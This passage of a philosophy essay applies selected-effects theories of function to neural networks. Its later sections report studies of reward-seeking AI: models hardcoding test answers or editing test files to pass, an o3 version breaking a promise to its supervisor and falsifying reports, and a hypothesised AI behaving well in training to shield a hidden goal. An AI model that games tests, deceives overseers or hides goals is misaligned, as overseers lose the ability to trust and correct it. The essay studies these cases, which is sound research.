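Group-relative training seems to meet Garson's population condition, though this is an inference from the 2024 definition, since Garson doesn't discuss the method. A good answer raises the average and so reduces how much the program strengthens the other good answers. The advantages always add up to zero, so one answer can gain only if another loses. The probabilities of all the answers also add up to 100%, but that alone isn't enough, because the same is true of the shares of Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, which aren't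 a population by Garson's standard.

Garson wanted populations not to depend on anyone's choice, and here an engineer chooses how many answers to compare. But that choice affects the training itself, because comparing eight answers instead of four alters which answers affect one another and how the weights change. By contrast, an ecologist's decision about which wolves to study does not affect the wolves.

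The definition also requires a common resource, and an advantage is less clearly a resource than food or a growth factor is. The answers are also brief events, and only the model's disposition to give similar answers lasts. These dispositions do compete for a more concrete resource, the limited number of attempts at each question in a training run. The more often the model gives one kind of answer, the fewer chances other kinds have to earn a reward. This is also true of the simpler method with A and B, so reinforcement learning probably meets the condition in general, and the group-relative method just makes the competition more direct.

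### When the training data supplies the answer

In supervised learning and next-word prediction, the network doesn't have to find the right output by trial. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned from labelled images to sort pictures into 1,000 categories.

Mathematically, the difference can be very small. In a common form of supervised learning, the change in weights is the learning rate times the gradient of the log-probability of the correct output. This is the policy-gradient rule with a reward of 1 and a baseline of 0, applied to an output from the data instead of one the network has tried. If A is the correct output and starts at 50%, one step again moves it to about 73%. But if the correct output is a word that starts with a probability of one in a thousand, a network trained by reinforcement learning would need about a thousand attempts on average before it got a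 reward for that word. Supervised learning makes the word more likely at once, even though the network has never produced it.

So the word has no past effect in this network that could explain why it became more likely. If selection takes place here, it has to act on something inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) take this view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the "loss", a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the correct answers. They accept that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. But they don't think this difference matters to theories that base content on function, because evolution and training both create a standard of normal performance.

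They may be dismissing the difference too quickly. Selected effects theorists care that a mutation has to do some good before selection can spread it. A gradient is only a prediction of what a small change in the weights would do, and the program makes the change because of that prediction, before any network with the new weights has done anything. This is more like the driver who takes an untried road because of an expected result.

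One response is that a process of real trials could produce the same network. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network with small random mutations, which the program accepts with a probability that depends on how they change the loss. As the mutations become very small, this process becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. But on the selected effects theory, functions depend on actual history, so an equivalent process isn't enough. Each mutation changes the loss before the program decides whether to keep it, whereas gradient descent calculates each change before making it.

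A better response is that training continues after the change. Suppose a group of weights comes to detect a useful pattern in the text. It may have appeared because of a calculation, but it then helps the network predict the next word in thousands of later examples. If other changes to the network weaken it, the loss rises and the program tends to restore it. Its actual contribution to good predictions then helps explain why it is still there. Parts of the network can also affect one another's chances of being strengthened, because once one part has corrected an error, less error is left to strengthen another part that would have corrected it. So a part of a network could have a function on Garson's theory even if the network was trained entirely by supervised learning.

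*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training as selection more loosely. It treats a network's random starting weights as the variation, from which training amplifies useful patterns and diminishes the rest. This is rather like how a developing brain starts with more synapses than it keeps.

Arthur counts neural networks as a case of "cumulative selection", which requires random variation, states that differ in how long they persist, and enough continuity for each state to build on the last. It doesn't require a population or reproduction. Arthur illustrates this with a lock whose 23 wheels each show a letter of the alphabet. Finding the right combination by guessing all 23 letters at random, once a second, would take about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays put once it is right, the search takes about ten minutes. This explains well how training can produce something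 complicated from a single network. But Arthur defines an adaptation as whatever makes a state more persistent, so the definition doesn't by itself distinguish a function from mere durability, which was also the problem with the rocks on the beach.

### Functions in language models

Philosophers have discussed functions in language models mainly to find out whether the models' internal states represent anything. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of doing so. They don't think it matters that a model learns about the world only from text, since most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written. The harder question is whether training gives any internal state such a function.

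Their main argument concerns the training after next-word prediction. In their example, human judges rank pairs of answers only by factual accuracy, and training makes the model more likely to give the more accurate answer. Internal states that track the facts then last because they help to produce true answers, so tracking the facts becomes their function, even if the model still makes mistakes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues that next-word prediction stabilises a disposition to produce probable text, whereas training on human ratings tends to select against unsuitable answers because of what they mean.

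Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that this later training is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already impressive after training on next-word prediction alone. But a short period of selection that changes a single trait can give that trait a function, as with the peppered moths' dark wings. Later training has also become more and more central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog.

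Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-word prediction can be enough. Their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. The researchers then trained a separate program to work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they altered the activity to match a different board, the network's predictions changed to suit that board. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the network did equally well in games with an opening move left out of its training. The states that track the board therefore seem to exist because they helped the network to predict moves.

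Grindrod's case against next-word prediction is that a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing. This shows that a model can predict text without tracking the world, but training on real text may still select for tracking the world, since the facts often determine what comes next in real text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are fixed and every move is either legal or not. Ordinary conversation is much messier, so the Othello result may hold only in some areas.

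Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes a more general objection. Theories like Millikan's explain what a state represents by what selection favoured it for, but this explanation works only if the rest of the system already uses the state as a guide. Wu argues that such theories can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything, because they presuppose the kind of organisation that needs explaining. Language models make the problem pressing, because they perform very well and it isn't clear that they ever came to represent anything.

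Othello-GPT may be a partial answer. It began with random weights, and training produced both the states that track the board and the processing that uses them, so the organised use didn't have to exist beforehand. Wu could reply that these states might still be mere statistical summaries, because representation in the relevant sense requires operations sensitive to what a state is about. That would be a problem for the claim about representation, but it wouldn't show that the states have no function, because a heart has a function without representing anything. Wu also accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation.

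*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) suggests looking at what people use a model for instead of how training shaped it. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict words. A part of the chatbot that helps it answer has the function of doing whatever provides that help, even if no engineer knows the part exists. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that lasted, so on this view the minerals had the function of forming them.

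This is similar to Kitcher's view of the screw that accidentally connects two parts of a machine, and like that view, it doesn't explain why the part is there. On this view, if a company stopped using its chatbot to answer questions and used it to write advertisements, the functions of the chatbot's parts could change even though nothing inside it had. The paper replies that researchers who study the insides of models mostly want to know how the parts contribute to the tasks people use the models for now. That is a good reason to study a model, but someone who wants to know why the model has those parts still needs its training history. A part can have both kinds of function, just as a fire escape built for emergencies can also be used for drying washing.

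### Copies of a trained model

Millikan requires that anything with a direct function be a copy, and nothing discussed so far has clearly been one. But people do copy trained models. A model's weights are a file, and a company that offers the model to the public runs many copies of that file at once. These copies easily meet Kingsbury's three conditions for copying, since different weights in the original would have meant different weights in the copies. The copying is usually far more exact than DNA copying.

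Coelho Mollo and Millière's "Swamp LLM", a counterpart of Millikan's accidental double, is an untrained network whose random initial weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. On their view, its internal states have no functions, though even brief training would start to give them some. An ordinary copy of the trained model's file would have the same weights, but its states would have the same functions as the original's because they descend from states that training selected.

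Developers commonly save several versions of a model, test them, and release the one that does best. The versions vary, compete for a single release, and have actually performed differently in the tests, and people make many copies of the winner because of how it performed. This is differential reproduction, and it satisfies the traditional selected effects theory much more plainly than a change in the weights does. Any feature that helped the winner beat the other versions could get a direct function this way. Copying alone wouldn't give it one, since people can copy a useless file too.

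This explanation has limits. Copying a file copies every weight in it, including those that made no difference to the tests, just as an animal's offspring inherit genes that did nothing for it. A feature that all the versions shared can't explain why one was chosen over the others. If a company trains its next model from new random weights, the line of copied weights ends there, although the company may reuse its methods and data.

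Developers also train one model on text written by another, which is called distillation. The new model, or "student", may have far fewer weights than the "teacher", so the weights aren't copied. The student instead acquires the teacher's way of answering. Distillation also meets Kingsbury's conditions, because if the teacher had answered differently, the student would have learned to answer differently. Developers often discard the teacher's wrong answers first, so that only the successful ones are reproduced.

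For the student, distillation is supervised learning, because the teacher's text supplies the correct output. If the teacher checks its arithmetic because checking led to rewarded answers, and the student checks because the teacher did, then the teacher's earlier successes help explain what the student does. So supervised learning can pass on the function of a behaviour, even if the student never found that behaviour by trial and was never rewarded for it.

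Next-word prediction may do the same with human language. Grindrod denies that it gives a model's internal states the right functions, but uses Millikan's theory to argue that the model's words can still be meaningful. On that theory, people keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for speakers and listeners. A statement, for example, has the function of giving the listener a belief. A model learns from a record of people using language, and Grindrod thinks its words belong to the same lineage as human words if their function helps explain why the model produces them.

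Grindrod excludes very simple programs that choose each word based only on the previous one, because they aren't sensitive to why people use words as they do. Millikan's theory may not exclude them. Even a simple program writes "you" after "thank" because people have often written "thank you", which they do because thanking people works. Whether the program is simple or complex, the phrase gets its function from what it has done for people, even if no one rewarded the program for using it.

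## Which effect a rewarded behaviour is for, and what trained models go on to pursue

When a rat presses a lever for food, the press has a chain of effects. The lever clicks, the dispenser drops a pellet, the rat tastes something sweet, and the pellet nourishes it. "Getting food" covers most of this chain, and is usually precise enough because the effects occur together. But a pellet can be sweet and contain no calories, and then it matters whether the press is for sweetness or for nourishment. The same question arises for a language model rewarded in training whenever its code passes a set of tests. Code can pass tests without working properly, so we can ask whether the model's behaviour is for passing tests or for producing code that works.

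### Effects that always occur together

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that selection can't settle questions like these. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a frog feeds itself by snapping at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose for simplicity that the flies in the frog's habitat are exactly the small, dark, moving things. Then snapping at flies benefits the frog as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because the snaps are the same. Fodor concludes that we can equally well describe the frog's detector as being for either. He was attacking theories that use functions to explain what mental states represent, but if he is right, functions themselves are indeterminate.

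Millikan and others reply that selection favours a trait *for* an effect only if that effect helped to cause the selection. A heart's pumping and thumping have always gone together, but only the pumping kept animals alive. The click of the lever is also a side effect if a rat would learn to press a silent lever just as well. The noise of the dispenser may be different, because Skinner's rats had learned to treat it as a reward before they pressed a lever, so making the noise was part of what strengthened their pressing.

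Fodor later turned to properties that always occur together. Every figure with three straight sides has three angles, and he assumes that the laws of nature give every creature with a heart a kidney too. But hearts and kidneys do different things, so they can have different roles in a history of selection even if every animal has both. Having three sides and having three angles may have exactly the same effects, but then it is doubtful that they are two properties.

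### Every link in the chain

Appealing to causes helps less when one effect leads to another. In Neander's example, a gene alters the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in its blood. The antelope takes up more oxygen, so it can move to higher ground and find richer pasture in summer. The better food improves its health, and so its chances of surviving and reproducing. Unlike the heart's thump, which is a side effect, all of these effects helped cause the gene to be selected, so the theory seems to imply that the altered haemoglobin is for all of them.

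Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Carolyn Price argues that every trait has one correct function and offers principles for finding it, though Berent Enç has raised problems for those principles. Millikan accepts a series of functions, which has the advantage of showing where a failure occurs, since a slipping paw and a jammed dispenser interrupt the series at different points.

Neander gets a more definite answer by asking what a system can respond to. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but can't detect nutrition, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. Garson and Papineau compare this with Millikan's approach, using their imaginary rat in which food preserves a synapse that responds to red things. On Millikan's approach, the synapse's activity represents something edible, because eating succeeds only if something edible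 is there. Neander would say it represents something red. If the rat then bites a red object that isn't food, she would say the synapse has performed its function, while on Millikan's approach it has misrepresented the object.

Both sides agree that the synapse survived because it got the rat fed. Their disagreement about what the synapse represents doesn't shorten the chain of effects. But if a function comes from reward, the chain includes only effects that contributed to strengthening the behaviour. A well-fed rat may live longer and have more offspring, but this doesn't strengthen its pressing, so the chain ends before those effects. Experiments can help to identify which effects did contribute.

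### Rats that work for saccharin

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no nourishment, because it passes through the body unchanged. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby used it as a reward for hungry rats, and the rats kept working for it even though the sweetness kept arriving without food. If they had worked for it only because they had learned to associate sweetness with food, they should have lost interest, just as a rat stops pressing a lever when the dispenser stays empty. Sheffield and Roby took the rats' persistence as evidence that a sweet taste is a reward in its own right.

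Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for saccharin solution. On Garson's theory, the function of pressing is to get the sweet taste, and pressing performs that function. Nourishing the rat can't be a function of this kind, because no press for saccharin has ever nourished it.

The answer is different if the press takes its function from the rat's learning mechanism, which presumably evolved because it made rats repeat what had nourished them. Swithers and Davidson suggest that animals may use sweet taste to predict how many calories a food contains. If so, treating sweetness as a reward is one way the mechanism normally gets rats fed. The press for saccharin then has the derived function of nourishing the rat, which it never performs.

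This failure can be dangerous. In a 1967 experiment by Elliot Valenstein, rats with plenty of food preferred a 3% glucose solution to saccharin, but rats on restricted food for 30 days preferred the saccharin. Drinking it still gave them the taste that had reinforced the drinking. Valenstein noted that this surprising preference for saccharin doesn't always occur, but that when it does, the rats may starve unnecessarily.

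The two theories agree more about sugar, because nourishment can also strengthen a preference without taste. *Ingestive Classics* (Sclafani, 2016) describes a 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman gave hungry rats a flavoured saccharin drink and then put nutritious food directly into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2012) reports that animals still preferred a sweet taste without nutrition, but it was a much weaker reinforcer than sugar, and their responding for it didn't increase over time as it did for sugar. So when a rat presses for sugar, the taste and the nourishment probably both strengthen the pressing, and both are direct functions of it.

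The same findings complicate the saccharin example, because a rat may work less hard for saccharin than for sugar. However, rats that had saccharin for 165 days in a row showed no decline in their preference for it. Even if saccharin strengthens pressing only weakly, it does so without nourishing the rat.

### Code that passes its tests

Engineers often train language models to program by running the model's code on a set of tests and rewarding the model if the code passes. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the tests use three lists. The model could write a real sorting program, or one that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers, which would be useless for any other list. Both programs pass and earn the same reward. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely write answers to the test cases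 into their code, which is one of several unintended ways they score well.

Passing the tests is a direct function of both behaviours, because passing triggered the reward. Writing the real sorting program is also for an earlier effect, sorting the lists, because that is how the program passed. Millikan describes functions as generally as the explanation of how they work allows, as with the fruit flies' insulating skins. The tests tried only three lists, but the real program sorted them by a method that works for any list, which the program with stored answers did not have. Writing the real program was therefore for sorting lists in general.

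Whether the model's behaviour is for passing tests or for producing working code therefore depends on which disposition the reward strengthened, though the reward record may look the same in both cases. If the model acquired a disposition to solve the problem it is given, that disposition is for producing working code and thereby for passing tests. If it acquired a disposition to do whatever will pass, that disposition is for passing tests, because passing is what all its successes had in common, even if most of them involved working code.

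On Millikan's account, a tool has the derived function its designers intended, so the engineers' intentions set a further standard. If they set up the training to produce a model that writes working code, that is what the model is for, whatever the tests rewarded. A model that prints stored answers then does what training reinforced but not what the engineers wanted, much as pressing for saccharin gets the rat sweetness but no nourishment.

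The function of a rat's learning mechanism doesn't depend on agreement about what it is for, but engineers may want different things from the same model, and some may mainly want a high score to advertise. On neither account is being useful to later customers a direct function of the code. If no customers ran the programs during training, their satisfaction can't have affected the reward.

### The coin at the right-hand end

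Past effects determine a behaviour's function, but they don't determine what the system will do when conditions change. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play it by rewarding the network for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network ran past it and carried on to the end. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous example of a system that produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

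The coin and the end of the level always went together during training, as in the case of Fodor's frog and its flies. But the causal reply is easy to apply here, because people wrote the reward rule. Collecting the coin triggered the reward, and reaching the end mattered only because the coin was there. Running right therefore had the function of getting the coin by reaching the end. When the coin is moved, running right still takes the character to the end but fails to get the coin, like a lever press when the dispenser has jammed.

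What the rewards left open was the network's disposition. A network that looked for the coin could have collected the same coins during training as one that ran right, and earned the same rewards. In both networks, the behaviour would have had the function of getting the coin. The two would pursue different things only in the sense that, once the coin moved, one would go to the coin and the other to the end of the level. (Whether either would have a goal is a further question.)

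Training can also favour one of two equally rewarded dispositions over the other. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a system that mixes several policies. Policy *i* has a share *w*ᵢ of the system's behaviour and an average reward *r*ᵢ. Its share depends on an adjustable score, so that a higher score gives it a larger share. (Each share is *e* to the power of the policy's score, divided by the total of these quantities for all the policies.) If training adjusts the scores by following the gradient of the average reward, each score changes at the rate

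*w*ᵢ × (*r*ᵢ − average reward of the whole mixture).

Suppose an untrained network wanders about in 70% of games, runs right in 20% and heads for the coin in 10%. Wandering earns nothing and the other two policies earn 1, so the average reward is 0.3. The score for running right rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, while that for heading for the coin rises at only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. By the time wandering has fallen to about 2%, the network runs right in about 90% of games and heads for the coin in about 8%, which is less often than at the start, even though the two policies always earned the same reward.

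This depends on the training method. With a variant called natural gradient ascent, the shares follow the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. Two policies with equal rewards then keep the same ratio, so the network would end up running right in two-thirds of games and heading for the coin in the rest. With both methods, running right stays ahead only because it was more common to begin with. Real networks don't contain such neatly separate policies, but some dispositions may well be easier for them to learn than others, and running right is perhaps easier than recognising a coin.

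Engineers could have exposed the difference by moving the coin in some training levels, since running right would then have earned less. This is the standard remedy when a system has learned the wrong thing, but it works only if someone can think of a situation where the two dispositions would earn different rewards.

### Motivations that fit the same rewards

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies similar reasoning to advanced AI systems. Its unit of selection is the "cognitive pattern", defined as a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions (quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). For example, a pattern in a cleaning robot might make it grab whatever it has classified as trash in the middle of its view. A pattern has more influence the more the AI's actions depend on it.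 In this model, training increases a pattern's influence to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. The outcome also depends on how likely each pattern was before any selection, just as the outcome in the CoinRun example depended on the starting shares.

This is close to the selected effects theory, but Mallen and Shlegeris use it to predict what an AI will want. They describe three common predictions: that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, that reward will leave them with a collection of habits, each suited to a particular context, and that they may end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. An AI with such a goal could behave well in training to protect the goal from modification. An AI of any of these kinds could earn high rewards, so its behaviour in training wouldn't show which kind it was.

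The function of that behaviour would not distinguish the three AIs either. Suppose they all give a user the same correct answer, and training reinforces the answer because it is correct. Answering correctly then has the same direct function in each of them. Yet they could act very differently once training is over and nobody is checking their answers. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also warns that the model leaves out how an AI's reflection might change its motivations.

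The model is a way of reasoning about these possibilities, not an experiment that decides between them. In it, "motivation" means whatever best predicts an AI's behaviour, whether or not any part of the AI resembles a motive. Some people think certain motivations are likelier because they require less computation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that an AI with a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning to check whether earning reward still serves that goal. If the answer during training is always yes, the check never changes what the AI does, and training might gradually remove it, leaving an AI that just tries to do well in training. This is plausible, but it depends on whether networks lose unused reasoning of this kind.

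### Which dispositions spread

Another argument is that training reinforces a widely useful pattern more often. Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task has about 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are ten kinds, but only about ten chances if there are a thousand. A pattern of working out what will earn a reward and then doing it can be useful in all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds there are. *Physics of RL* studies this idea in a toy mathematical model. Even if the reward-seeking pattern is very unlikely at first, it becomes dominant when the training is varied enough, and the amount of variety needed roughly follows a power law.

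In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues try to make such arguments more rigorous. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They test it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

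This comes closest, of the recent work on trained models, to what a selected effects theorist wants to know, because it concerns why a trait became more common. But a trait can spread without having a function. Suppose a model happens to write longer answers when it checks its arithmetic, and a reward for correct arithmetic makes both the checking and the longer answers more common. The length has then spread because it accompanied something useful, as the heart's thump did by accompanying pumping. To show that the length has a function, one would have to show that it helped to earn the reward itself.

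### What a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on such beliefs, whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows the developers' wishes, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

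They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, because a capable model might recognise a prompt stating the grader's preferences as a test. In a typical pair, one copy of the model got documents saying that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy got documents that said the opposite. If both copies tend to write what they believe the grader prefers, the original model was probably sensitive to the grader.

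The grader and the users must have conflicting preferences for the method to work. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that the others shared it. A model might then have written list comprehensions to please its users, because it assumed that they agreed with the grader. The researchers also checked the method on three models trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

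They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from different stages of a single training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and European law. The trend was clear on short Python problems but weaker and less certain on some other tasks.

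Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
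|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw the documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

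Like the devaluation test on rats, this experiment can show that a behaviour depends on a belief about its result, but it can't show what the behaviour is for. An accidental duplicate of the late o3 would get the same score, even though its behaviour would have no function.

The evidence about o3 is also limited because it comes from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and because training a model on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by comparing Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may not have produced the effect. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result with a new model could mean only that the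 method needs more adjustment.

### Rewarding the same act in different ways

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a reward for passing unit tests, which check small parts of a program. Both models had learned to pass by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the researchers measured how much more often each model wrote list comprehensions when it believed the grader preferred them. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points before the reward training to 86 after it. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15.

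The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them. Editing the files had the direct function of passing the tests, but this function doesn't predict that a model will also change its coding style to suit a grader. It fits just as well with a model that edits test files and is otherwise unchanged.

How training presents a rewarded act may also affect what else the model learns. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier findings that training models to cheat for reward can make them misbehave in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting partly prevents this by telling the model during training that it may cheat, or even asking it to, so that earning the reward no longer means defying the developers. The model can edit the same test file and earn the same reward with or without such an instruction, and in both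 cases the edit is for passing the tests. Yet the resulting models may behave differently elsewhere. Models trained with inoculation prompting can still generalise badly.

Evidence from inside a network can come closer to showing what a part of it is for. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found representations inside its model Claude Fable 5 that distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. This distinction grew during training, along with reasoning about graders that the model didn't put into words. When the researchers altered the network's activity to counteract its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. So the representation was helping the model earn reward at that point. If it had also done so earlier, and training strengthened it for that reason, helping to earn reward is one of its direct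 functions. Researchers could test this by suppressing the representation from early in a training run and seeing whether it still grew.

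## Whether functions acquired in training amount to goals

A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it has no goals. So even if training has given a network's behaviour a function, it doesn't follow that the network has a goal. Butlin treats functions and goals as two different standards by which an activity can succeed or fail. Neither standard applies to a glacier, since nothing it does to a valley counts as a mistake. A heart can fail to perform its function, while an animal can also fail to achieve its goals. Philosophers disagree about what a system needs, besides functions, to have goals.

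### Behaviour governed by thought

Butlin starts from the work of Fred Dretske, a philosopher who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that this requires learning. On Dretske's account, a system's output is an action if it comes about in the following way:

1. The system has an internal state that goes along with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
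3. It learns this partly because the state goes along with the feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things, including some red pellets, which taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. The connection forms because the state is a good sign of red pellets, so pecking when it occurs tends to be rewarded. From then on, according to Dretske, the state represents red pellets, and the bird pecks because it thinks, in a minimal sense, that they are there.

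Dennett objected in 1991 that evolution or design could set up the same arrangement, so it isn't clear why learning should matter. Butlin answers that without the learning requirement, thermostats and some plants would be agents. A thermostat has a state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some state that correlates with the season. Butlin accepts that this isn't a full defence, and suggests that agents also need some independence from the information that went into making them, which learning provides.

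Butlin himself objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. After training, some pattern of activity in the image classifier AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to answer "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the answer because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, and on Dretske's account it labels the picture "panda" because it thinks there is a panda in it. Butlin finds this implausible because AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. It performs the function of classifying pictures, but a heart performs a function too. Dretske would also have disliked the result, since he wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because intelligence has to come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, as Dretske had earlier discussed artificial networks that learn.

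### How credit passes back to earlier acts

Butlin looks for the missing condition in the difference between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. AlexNet's output doesn't affect which picture it gets next, but a move in a game changes the position the system faces next. To do well, a system trained by reward has to learn which moves have instrumental value, meaning that they lead to positions where more reward is available.

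Butlin proposes that all and only agents have goals, and that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Functions belong to features of a system, such as a disposition or a group of weights, whereas goals belong to the whole system, because that is what interacts with its surroundings over a series of inputs and outputs.

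His main example is DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. It uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after doing *a* in situation *s*. After each act, the program adjusts this estimate in proportion to the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received for the act, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best act in the new situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when the act turned out better than estimated.

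In a hypothetical game, a character opens a door, which earns no reward, and then takes the treasure behind it, which earns 10. The program's estimates for both acts start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the step size is 0.5, so the program adds half of each error to the estimate. On the first run, the error for opening the door is 0 because the estimate for taking the treasure is still 0. The error for taking the treasure is 10, so that estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the error for opening the door is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. That estimate reaches 4.5 on the third run and eventually approaches 9.

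Now suppose there is a coin worth 3 outside the door, and taking it ends the game. The estimate for taking the coin can't rise above 3, so after three runs through the door, the system will prefer opening the door to taking the coin, even though opening the door has never itself earned a reward. To explain why the system opens the door, we have to mention what it can do next. Butlin thinks this kind of explanation attributes a goal to the whole system.

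If γ were 0, the estimate for opening the door would stay at 0, and the system would always take the coin. One setting in the program can therefore determine whether a learner can have goals in Butlin's sense. The boundary is not very sharp, though. If γ were 0.1, the estimate for opening the door would eventually reach 1. The system would still take a coin worth 3, but it would open the door if the coin were worth only 0.5.

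Butlin counts both R-Max and Monte Carlo control as enough for agency, because a system using either method comes to prefer acts that make later rewards possible. R-Max keeps tables of what each act leads to and what reward each situation brings, and uses them to look ahead a fixed number of steps. Monte Carlo control records the total reward that followed each act, without recording which situation the act led to.

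### Bandits, frozen systems and mimics

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between several levers that pay out randomly at different rates. It learns from reward which lever is best, but no choice changes the situation it faces next. Butlin concludes that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents. A good system sometimes tries a lever that looks worse in order to learn more about it. One could object that this is a means to later reward, but designers usually build in the rule for how much to explore, so the system hasn't learned to do this.

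A rat with one lever seems to be in much the same position, since a press brings a pellet and leaves the lever as it was, but the rat's learning is sensitive to instrumental value. The rat has to cross the chamber before it can press, and crossing brings a pellet only because the rat then presses the lever. This is true even if the experimenter records only the presses. Butlin left the application to biology for later work, but said it would support his view if most animals turned out to be agents and most plants and organs did not.

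Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well, and then use it with fixed weights. Such a system can no longer learn from reward, but Butlin still counts it as an agent because its outputs result from the right kind of process. On this view, an untrained system isn't an agent, even though it can learn. It becomes one gradually, as learning explains more of what it does.

Butlin's verdict on mimics is harder to accept. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The second network opens the same doors and takes the same treasure, but Butlin denies that it has goals. Instrumental value explains why DQN made the moves in the training data, but the process that trained the mimic responded only to the data. As with distillation, the mimic's door-opening can still have the function of reaching the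 treasure. On Butlin's view, then, the mimic can have an agent's behaviour and functions without having a goal. This is consistent, but anyone playing against the two networks would have no reason to treat them differently.

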